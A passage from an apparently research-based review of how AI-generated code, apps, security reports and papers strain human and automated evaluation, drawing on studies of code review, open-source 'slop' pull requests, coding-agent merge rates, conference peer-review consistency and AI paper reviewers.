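| Projects worked on | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +30% |

Busy periods might explain some of the increase in commits, since people tend to try new tools when they have a lot to do. So the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software, raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

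Demirer and colleagues explain why the gains shrink by modeling each step as a combination of the previous step's output and human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is very high, more code can replace human effort, but if it is zero, extra code is useless without more effort, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to the bicycle case.

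If the previous step's output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, this step's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is (σ − 1)/σ, σ is the elasticity, and θ is how strongly a small increase in one step's output affects the next. With their estimates of 0.25 for σ and 0.75 for θ, ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files, then 30% more commits, and eventually 9% more releases, close to the observed 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next step's output by only 59%.

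The elasticity describes autocomplete better than it describes newer tools. The researchers estimated it from autocomplete alone and assumed it was the same at every step. Agents that work alongside developers increased files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with those steps. As tools take over more of the later steps, the gap between code written and software released may narrow.

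The release figure is also less certain than the commit figure. It covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool, and most had not. A release can contain any number of changes, so some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases.

### Review inside one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

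| | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer a month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI may account for only part of the doubling. Comparing developers with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that adopting and continuing to use AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold. The researchers could not determine what caused the rest of the increase because it affected all developers at once.

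The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Together with the table, this implies that about two-thirds more pull requests received a written human comment. The total amount of careful review therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment.

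The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that some of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary. But a team undoes a change only when someone notices the fault and traces it. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had many new projects, where the gains were largest, and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

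Human reviewers also gave code less attention at organisations that work on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for those without. Many of the pull requests without detectable AI use may still have contained AI-written code.

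### Pull requests from strangers

A company's developers work with their reviewers every day, so they have a reason to make their changes easy to check. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and modify, also receive pull requests from strangers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.2 million pull requests to 294 widely used projects. Its title compares AI-generated contributions to an attack that floods a website with traffic.

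They used a *Bayesian structural time series*, a statistical model that learns how a quantity normally behaves and projects it forward. The model learned from weekly data for 2023 and 2024, then projected 2025 as if nothing had changed. The researchers treated the difference between the projection and what happened as the effect of AI:

| Contributors | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
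| All | 6.8% above projection | 1.1% below |
| Returning | 6.9% above | 3.5% below |
| One-time | 5.8% above | 18.2% below |

The merge rate for one-time contributors was about 41%, compared with a projected rate of about 50%. But returning contributors sent most of the additional pull requests, about 497 of the 520 a week.

The evidence that AI caused these changes is indirect. The researchers did not identify which pull requests used AI, and they had no comparison group, so their estimates of AI's effect include the effects of everything else that changed in 2025. A test that set the start of the change to January 2024 found no false effect on pull requests, which is reassuring. But the merge rates in the table are inconsistent. If the rate fell by at least 3.5% in both groups, and the mix of contributors hardly changed, the overall rate should have fallen by more than 1.1%. The estimated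 sizes of the changes therefore depend heavily on the separate projections.

### A capable newcomer's chances

Extra bad pull requests would lower the merge rate without harming a capable newcomer, as long as maintainers still had time to read hers. Suppose projects normally receive 100 pull requests from one-time contributors and merge 50. If six bad ones are added, projects still merge 50, and the rate falls to 47%. The figures from Afroz and colleagues imply that they merged only about 43 of the 106. The lower rate must therefore reflect fewer accepted contributions as well as more bad ones.

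There are at least three possible explanations. Maintainers may have rejected work they would once have accepted, which would directly reduce a capable newcomer's chances. People who used to send good work may have sent worse work or stopped contributing. Or more newcomers may have returned after a successful first attempt, perhaps because AI made the second one easier, and so left the one-time group. The study can't rule out this last explanation, which would be good news.

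Maintainers' accounts support the more pessimistic explanations. Afroz and colleagues also analysed a mailing list for open-source mentors. Some mentors wrote that mistakes in a beginner's code used to show what the person had misunderstood, which helped them teach. Code from an LLM hides those gaps. Contributors using AI had also claimed many of the simple tasks that projects set aside for beginners. Capable newcomers therefore had fewer easy ways to start and found it harder to show that they were worth teaching.

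In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, respondents cared more about how a contributor behaved during the review than about whether they had an established profile, so newcomers could still earn trust. But this helps newcomers only if someone opens their pull requests.

### What maintainers flag as slop

Some maintainers publicly label unwanted AI-generated contributions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". Removing false matches left 1,786 pull requests from just 76 projects.

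Flags were rare until mid-2025. The number rose from 62 for pull requests opened in January 2026 to 342 for those opened in May, then levelled off, with 327 in June and 335 in July. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for AI models, and Click, a toolkit for building command-line programs, together accounted for 42% of all flags. The typical affected project had only four or five.

These counts are a lower bound on what maintainers considered slop. They leave out bad pull requests that maintainers closed without adding one of the search terms, so the other 9,924 projects may have had the same problem. Deleted pull requests are also missing, and seven disappeared between the researchers' first collection and their manual check.

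The flags may also include work that was not AI-generated, because maintainers were judging by appearance. For 117 pull requests, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked like AI, and for another 439 the maintainer gave no reason. Part of the increase may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop", and the total can change considerably when a few projects adopt a label.

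Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of the flagged pull requests and closed half of the rest within about six and a half hours. This limited the effort spent on each one but left little time to discover that a suspicious contribution was good. In 82 cases, maintainers cited the author's profile. Automated filters looked for warning signs such as a new account, which genuine beginners may share with spammers. Authors protested in only 4% of cases, but that is weak evidence that the other decisions were right, because a discouraged newcomer may leave without protesting.

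### Acceptance rates for coding agents

Many pull requests now come openly from coding agents. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, compared five agents with human developers, using pull requests from January to July 2025 in projects with at least 100 stars. They counted only pull requests that maintainers or authors had already merged or closed. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, used the same collection but included those still open, and averaged the rates across types of task:

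| Author | Merged, of those decided | Merged, of all submitted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86% | 83% |
| Human developers | 83% | not measured |
| Cursor | 75% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 66% |
| Devin | 56% | 55% |
| GitHub Copilot | 55% | 45% |

Codex appears to have matched human developers' merge rate, but 98% of its pull requests received no recorded review comments. The high rate could mean that the code needed no discussion or that nobody examined it closely. Developers often assign tasks to an agent themselves, and merging work they requested is different from a maintainer judging a stranger's contribution. An agent's merge rate also depends on its mix of tasks. Projects merged 61% of Copilot's documentation changes but only 38% of its new features.

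Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests and found no explanation for 68% of them. Some of the pull requests were experiments that nobody meant to merge. An agent's rejection rate therefore doesn't show how often its code is faulty.

These rates describe agents from early and mid-2025, and the order has changed in later data. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that Claude's pull requests were more likely to be merged than those of Cursor, Copilot or Devin. Its lead over Codex was small enough to be due to chance. Claude, Copilot and Devin also had higher merge rates in the fourth quarter than in the first, which the paper suggests may reflect developers and agents adapting to each other.

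Agents are now common enough for these differences to matter. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues, based on more than 120,000 projects, that 22% to 29% of projects had adopted them by February 2026.

### More apps, but no more early use

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new software in four marketplaces. On the Apple App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New add-ons for Google's browser on the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, monthly releases had long been declining and fell to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. Releases did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

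For the first three, the researchers totaled the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on the App Store and by downloads on the other two. Total early use did not rise on any of them, and on Chrome it continued a decline that began before agents arrived.

The share of apps with almost no audience also grew. During 2025, the share of App Store releases with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The share of Google Play apps with fewer than 100 downloads rose less.

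This could mean that the additional apps were poor or that people never came across them. Demirer and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations. As with the ebooks, the researchers could see roughly how many people chose an app but not how many had come across it.

They are more confident that the extra apps did not benefit users by serving specialised tastes, because such apps should at least have attracted a modest audience. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the number of successes can grow even as the failure rate rises, as in the invented game store. On the App Store, the share of releases with ten or more ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, so the number of such apps would still have grown if total releases rose by more than half. Monthly releases at least doubled between early 2025 and April 2026.

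Some users may have benefited even though total use stayed flat, because a person who switches from a clumsy budgeting app to a better one adds little or nothing to the total. But the figures make it unlikely that the surge produced many new hits, at least within the apps' first three months. Some apps may need longer to improve and find users.

### Stars and downloads

Users who can't judge code often look at its popularity. A GitHub star takes one click and requires no use of the software, so it is easier to fake than a merged contribution. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identifies 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts involved in campaigns to add fake stars. Those projects are a small fraction of the hundreds of millions on GitHub, but fake stars may do the most harm among unknown projects, where a few hundred stars can make one stand out.

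The number of fake-star campaigns shows that people expect stars to be worth something. Whether fake stars attract real users is a separate question in the study, and the number of campaigns doesn't settle it. The experiments with random up-votes and donations suggest that a small early boost can attract more support, but software users can try a program and abandon it.

Researchers also use stars to choose which projects to study. The agent comparison required at least 100 stars, which is much easier to reach with fake stars than the 5,000 that Afroz and colleagues required. Both thresholds also exclude nearly all new projects, so these studies provide little evidence about whether a good new project gets noticed.

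Downloads are somewhat better evidence of use, because someone has at least obtained the software. But they don't show whether the person kept it, and an early lead can bring more downloads regardless of the software's quality, as happened with songs in the Music Lab experiment.

### When the items are valuable but the fixes are slow

Software maintainers want to hear about every serious security flaw, however many there are, but each report helps users only after someone has confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

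At first, false reports were the main difficulty. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had paid people who reported real flaws. It ended this six-year programme in January 2026, after AI-generated reports had cut the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to Afroz and colleagues. The Linux kernel's developers had trouble with duplicates, and directed AI-generated reports of known flaws away from their private security list. A duplicate may describe a real flaw, but a maintainer still has to recognise that someone has already reported it.

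Better AI tools reduce the number of false reports, but they can leave maintainers with more work. Suppose a project gets 60 reports a month, each report takes two hours to check, and each real flaw takes ten hours to fix. If one report in 30 is real, checking takes 120 hours and fixing the two flaws takes 20, for a total of 140. If one in six is real, checking takes the same time but fixing the ten flaws takes 100 hours, so the team needs 220 hours to deal with everything.

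Now suppose the tools improve until half the reports are real. Checking still takes 120 hours, but the 30 real flaws need 300 hours of fixing. The same team can fix ten, as it did originally, so users are no better protected than when one in six reports was real, and the backlog grows by 20 known flaws every month.

The team then has to rank the flaws to decide which to fix first. A wrong decision can do more harm than overlooking a good novel, because an attacker may use the same tools to find a flaw the team hasn't fixed yet. AI can also draft the fixes, but a maintainer must review each one, and a careless fix can break something else.

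## Tests of human evaluators

When an expert rejects a paper or a pull request, people usually don't learn whether another expert would have accepted it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has tested this twice by having two committees judge the same papers, much as Music Lab released the same songs to separate groups of listeners.

In this section, quality mostly means the judgement that a paper's reviewers share, which researchers infer from how much independent reviewers agree. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the reviewers make, so later citations are a second measure where available.

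### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two groups, so that each chosen paper went through the whole process twice. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat from 2021, in which the committees did not know they were part of an experiment.

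| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed mainly on what to reject. In 2014 both rejected the same 101 papers, both accepted the same 22, and they disagreed on 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

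Many of the disagreements were close calls. In 2021 the area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers and recommend decisions, marked the recommendations that could have gone the other way. If those cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but disagreement did not visibly rise. The number of reviewers grew about as fast, from 1,474 to more than 8,000. Growth alone therefore did not make selection worse, at least while the conference could still recruit enough reviewers.

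If the two committees make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is the square of each committee's validity. The experiments therefore imply a validity of about 0.74 in 2014 and 0.77 in 2021. Even with validity that high, half the accepted list can change because so many papers lie near the cut-off, where a small error decides the outcome.

Journals did no better in an older test described in *Publishing Without Journals* (2026). Researchers resubmitted published articles to the journals that had printed them, and only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

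### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

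The contrast is weaker than it looks, because accepted papers all had high scores and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. If the correlation across all submissions were 0.3 and the conference took the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers may have been worse at ranking strong papers, but the narrow range of scores and chance could explain most of the gap between 0.22 and 0.05.

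Reviewers still rejected one paper that went on to collect more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among accepted papers, citations correlated more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their reviews (0.25) than with their scores. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that a clearly written paper makes reviewers more confident and is also easier to build on. That explanation may not hold for papers polished by an LLM.

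Authors disagree about quality too. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors ranked their joint papers differently about a third of the time in a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment.

### Choosing from a larger pool

Even imperfect judges can benefit from a surge, because they have more to choose from. If quality and scores both follow a normal distribution,

average quality of selected items = validity × selection intensity

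where average quality is in standard deviations above the mean of the whole pool. *Selection intensity* is how far the selected items' scores lie above the average score, also in standard deviations. It depends only on the share selected, and is 1.27 for the top 25% and 1.84 for the top 8.3%.

Suppose reviewers with a validity of 0.6 choose a quarter of the items. Supply then triples, the number of places stays the same, and the added items are as good on average, and as varied, as the old ones:

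| | Validity | Share selected | Average quality of selected items | Chance for an item 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 0.6 | 25% | 0.76 | 74% |
| Supply triples | 0.6 | 8.3% | 1.10 | 41% |
| Supply triples and reviewers are overloaded | 0.41 | 8.3% | 0.76 | 27% |

The audience gains a lot if validity holds but nothing if it falls to about 0.41. The maker of an excellent item loses in both cases. If the added items are all too weak to be chosen, the selection is no better than before the surge, and any fall in validity makes it worse.

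The 2021 experiment also shows how arbitrary a very strict selection can be. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other highlights and the other picked 25, each about 3% of the total. They agreed on only three, compared with about one if they had picked at random. Highlights depend partly on how widely a paper might interest people, which may be harder to agree on than whether it deserves acceptance.

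Conferences have mostly not become stricter. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 papers in 2021 and 5,290 in 2025, about a quarter of submissions each time. At the same acceptance rate, the average accepted paper can stand out from the pool as much as before only if reviewers still judge quality as accurately. Readers also have more than twice as many accepted papers to sort through, so they depend more on the papers chosen as highlights, where the committees agreed least.

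### Assignments and experience

NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that reviewing them takes about 184,000 hours, or 92 working years. They assume two hours for each review, so the estimate can't show whether reviewers now spend less time on a paper than they used to.

Better data exist on how many papers each person handles. The figures for the ICLR conference come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), from the review counts in Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, and from the conference's own fact sheet, ICLR (2026):

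| ICLR | Submissions | Listed reviewers | Reviews per listed reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 3.1 | 11.6 |
| 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 2.5 | 14.1 |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 3.5 | 11.9 |

The reviewing load did not rise steadily, because ICLR doubled its list of reviewers in 2025 and its list of area chairs in 2026. Not everyone on the reviewer list took part. ICLR's retrospective on the 2026 conference reports that 18,054 people wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), citing *Nature*, reports that reviewers had two weeks to review five papers each, which may have led some to hand the work to AI.

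Reviewer recruitment fell behind submissions more clearly at ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for several language-technology conferences. The organisers' *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 62% between the January and May 2026 rounds, while the number of reviewers rose by 23% and the number of area chairs by less than 1%. The organisers lowered the qualifications required of reviewers, assigned more reviews to authors with several submissions, and warned that review quality might suffer. In software engineering, the number of papers per committee member at the ASE conference rose from 8.27 in 2020 to 10.45 in 2025, according to *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026).

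Rapid recruitment also brings in less experienced people. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports more first-time area chairs and describes growth as a source of noise. The chairs also noticed reviewers raising their scores to end long exchanges with authors, then staying silent or critical in private. Scores raised for this reason reflect the authors' persistence more than the paper's quality.

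Inexperienced reviewers do not necessarily lower standards. In an experiment at ICML 2020, another machine-learning conference, organisers selected and mentored new reviewers. Area chairs said that 30% of the new reviewers' reviews exceeded expectations, compared with 14% for regular reviewers, according to AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* (2020). But mentoring takes experts' time, which is scarce when submissions surge.

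Some older evidence on hurried reviewing comes from NeurIPS 2014, where reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, more favourable and less confident. There were too few late reviews to tell whether they reduced agreement between the committees.

### Whether validity has fallen

The best evidence on recent years comes from Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. They studied the ratings that ICLR reviewers gave before any discussion with authors. Their model treats each rating as the paper's quality plus random error, and estimates the size of the error by comparing how much ratings vary for one paper with how much they vary between papers. They then simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% by average rating:

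| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews of a paper | Chance that a top-tenth paper is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 25% |

Their figures imply that the validity of a paper's average rating fell from roughly 0.74 in 2023 to 0.60 in 2027 (the first reviews for 2027 came out in autumn 2026). With 32% of papers accepted each year, the average accepted paper would fall from 0.83 to 0.67 standard deviations above the mean.

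Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, so careless reviewing doesn't explain the decline up to 2025. The differences between papers shrank by more. Ratings of "clear accept" fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, and more papers were rated close to the cut-off. Either the added papers were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give high ratings. If the added papers were mostly middling, reviewers were as careful as before but had a harder task. Salganik and colleagues similarly expected success to be less predictable among songs of similar quality.

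As submissions more than doubled in 2027, ICLR moved from six rating levels to four, and the number of reviews per paper fell from about four to three. These two changes caused most of the sharp drop that year. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that truly belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points, and noisier ratings account for only 0.7 of those points. Restoring the 2026 number of reviews per paper would take about 33,000 more reviews and recover 2.3 points.

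Huang reaches a more reassuring result for 2017 to 2025. Huang uses final scores and decisions to estimate that a second committee would have reversed 20% to 25% of ICLR's decisions in a typical year, and finds no robust trend over the period.

The two studies used different scores. Huang's come from after discussion, when reviewers who first gave low scores have often raised them towards the others'. Discussion makes a paper's reviewers agree more, but in the 2021 experiment it barely changed the correlation between separate committees, which went from 0.575 to 0.586. Agreement within a committee can therefore overstate how reliable its verdict is. Huang's method did overstate consistency when tested against that experiment, predicting 21.9% disagreement when the actual figure was 26.6% among papers that reached a decision. The data also stop before the two years with the largest growth.

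Both studies rely on models, and Huang describes the NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements. Repeating those experiments at today's submission volume would provide much stronger evidence than either study.

### The same paper under a famous name

Reviewers who can't easily judge a paper's content may judge its author instead. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a real manuscript by two of the study's own authors, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. They varied only the name that reviewers saw:

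| Name shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

The first column comes from a summary in *Pandora's Box* (2023). People who accept an invitation because of a famous name might already be more generous reviewers, so the researchers randomly assigned one of the three versions to each person who had agreed to review without seeing a name.

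The paper was identical, so its quality cannot explain the difference of 42 percentage points in rejections. *Pandora's Box* notes that racial bias may have contributed as well as seniority, since Inoua is from Niger and has a name that reviewers would not take for American. The estimate also comes from only one manuscript and one pair of authors.

Most other evidence is consistent with this. In a controlled experiment at the WSDM conference in 2017, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions, according to *Publishing Without Journals*. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers to a conference have a smaller share of its papers when reviewers can see names. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a comparison of 28 economics journals, in which journals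 that showed reviewers the names were more likely to accept papers that later had little impact. Both comparisons are observational, and journals or conferences that hide names may differ in other ways. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that controlled studies are few, usually cover a single journal or conference, and can contradict one another.

Status is some evidence of quality. About 20% of submissions to ICLR in 2026 had no author on the conference's list of reviewers. According to ICLR's chairs, the conference accepted those that reached full review at about half the rate of other papers, though the chairs add that many were excellent. If a conference reviewed 100 papers from established teams and accepted 30, and reviewed 25 from unknown teams and accepted 15%, or about four, screening out the unknown teams would save a fifth of the reviewing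 and lose about a ninth of the accepted papers.

That trade may tempt an overloaded editor, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear. Fewer people then agree to read an unknown author's work, and those who do judge it more harshly. Hiding names removes much of that extra harshness, and NeurIPS and ICLR both hide them during review. But bookshops, game stores and software projects generally show who made each item.

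### Work that seems machine-made

Reviewers may also discount work because they think AI produced it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence for them. When some doubt remained, 19% would block a human-written change, compared with 44% for an AI-written one.

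These answers describe what people believe they do. Experiments that attach different labels to the same code have found smaller effects or none. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

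In an earlier study with 37 students, labelling work as machine-made slightly lowered acceptance, but the work was attributed to a repair tool that predated LLMs. In a third study, with 28 participants, telling people that an LLM had written some code led them to check it more and repair it better. A label can therefore help if it directs attention to work that needs it, but rating all AI-assisted work lower would penalise good work too.

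All three experiments concern code, where a reviewer can test a suspicion by running the program. Readers of novels or players of games may react more strongly to an AI label. The estimate that disclosing AI can roughly halve a game's reviews suggests that players do, but it does not come from an experiment that showed players the same game with and without a label.

Outside experiments, reviewers often have to guess whether AI was involved from clues such as the description, the tests and the history of changes. When they wrongly guess that it was, they discount human work that merely resembles AI output. This may have happened with some of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop.

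ICLR had more than 75,000 reviews to check for AI text in 2026, so it ran two detectors on them rather than trying to spot it by eye, and left area chairs to decide whether a flagged review was actually poor. Human checking was more decisive for invented references, because a person can establish whether a cited paper exists but usually can't tell from the prose alone who wrote a text. Software flagged papers, with many false alarms, and at least three people examined each one before the conference would reject it.

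### What people are best placed to assess

ICLR's chairs separate the question of whether a paper is correct from whether it is significant. Correctness is mostly objective, although checking it can take an enormous amount of work. Significance depends on a research community's taste, and the chairs argue that people should never give up that decision, because research exists to serve human understanding.

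There is little evidence that experts are good at deciding which work deserves attention. *Is novel research worth doing?* examines submissions to 49 journals and finds that reviewers' recommendations had little relation to a paper's novelty, although novel papers received more citations in their first year. Together with the NeurIPS citation data, this suggests that experts are more reliable at rejecting weak work than at identifying the few papers that will matter most.

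Human judgement has a firmer basis where the audience's response is the measure of quality, as with songs and novels. No expert can overrule listeners about what they enjoy, but one listener's taste is weak evidence of what others will enjoy, so many people have to judge. For research and code, people contribute most when they have time to examine the evidence, ask the author questions and decide whether the problem was worth solving.

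That favours giving experts fewer items and more time for each. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, raising the number of reviews per paper from three to eight increases the chance of acceptance for papers ranked in the top 3% to 10% from 74% to 90%, but takes nearly three times as many hours. They propose instead that many readers first rank short summaries and that only the leading papers get full reviews. At the noise level of ICLR 2027, this design recovers 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% for three full reviews each, and takes a little over half the expert time. The result depends heavily on the untested assumption that someone reading a summary judges about as well as someone reading the whole paper.

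Random errors do less lasting damage than shared ones, because authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Of the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 later appeared at other conferences or in journals. If two independent committees each have a 25% chance of rejecting an excellent paper, both will reject it only one time in 16. Resubmitting doesn't help in the same way when reviewers are biased against unknown names, because the next committee is likely to share that bias. Each resubmission also requires several more reviews from the same limited pool of experts.

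## Tests of automated evaluators

An expert needs hours to review a research paper, but an LLM can produce a review for a few cents. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports 23,652 reviews by six AI models at an average list price of 5.8 cents each. At that price, one review of each of the 40,458 papers under review at ICLR 2027 would cost about $2,350. Automated evaluation is the one kind of sorting that can grow as fast as supply, and it comes in three types:

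| Type | Example | What it estimates | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness check | Unit test, proof checker | Whether an item meets a formal requirement | People must state the right requirement |
| LLM judge | AI review of a paper | How good an expert would find the item | Biases, and errors that LLMs share |
| Recommender | A store's personalised list | What people will choose | People must try the items first |

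The tests below use several measures of quality: planted errors, experts' scores, a conference's decisions and answers that most people agree on.

### Correct and important

A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. It covers only the cases its author thought of. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a proof that passes covers every case in the theorem.

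In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Lean verified several of the proofs. Mathematicians can trust a verified proof without reading every line. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is important. It applies the same test to a proof that 61 + 72 = 133 as to the solution to a century-old problem, and a program could prove a million such sums in an afternoon. Mathematicians had already established that the famous problems mattered by working on them for decades. A new theorem that answers no existing question has no such history, so someone has to decide whether it deserves attention. In Achim's model, making content easier to produce does no harm when an editor can observe quality, but Lean lets a mathematics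 editor observe only correctness.

Developers are similarly cautious about tests. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, they relied less on test coverage for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. 55% said that working through critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written pull request, compared with 29% for a human-written one. If an AI tool wrote both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

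### Recommenders need an audience first

A recommender uses clicks, purchases and time spent to predict what each person will choose. More computers let it handle a larger catalogue, but they don't give people more time to produce the data it needs. It can compare a new item's description with those of older items, but it cannot learn how people respond until some of them try it, so people still have to spend time exploring untested items. It also learns from choices that its earlier lists influenced.

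An LLM judge can assess an item before anyone has tried it. This could make it more useful during a surge of content, if its scores predict quality.

### AI reviews of research papers

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews on 22,977 papers in late 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the system finished in less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. It examined each paper in five stages, using tools to run code and search the literature, then checked and revised its draft review. The AI reviews were labeled as such, gave no scores and did not replace human reviewers.

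In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, they most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

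Biswas and colleagues also had an LLM plant 783 flaws in published papers. They compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review:

| Type of planted flaw | Caught by single prompt | Caught by full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation methods | 52% | 75% |
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The significance stage caught 53% of those flaws, but some of its findings did not reach the final review. Another LLM judged whether each review had caught the flaw. The test did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to everything would also have done well.

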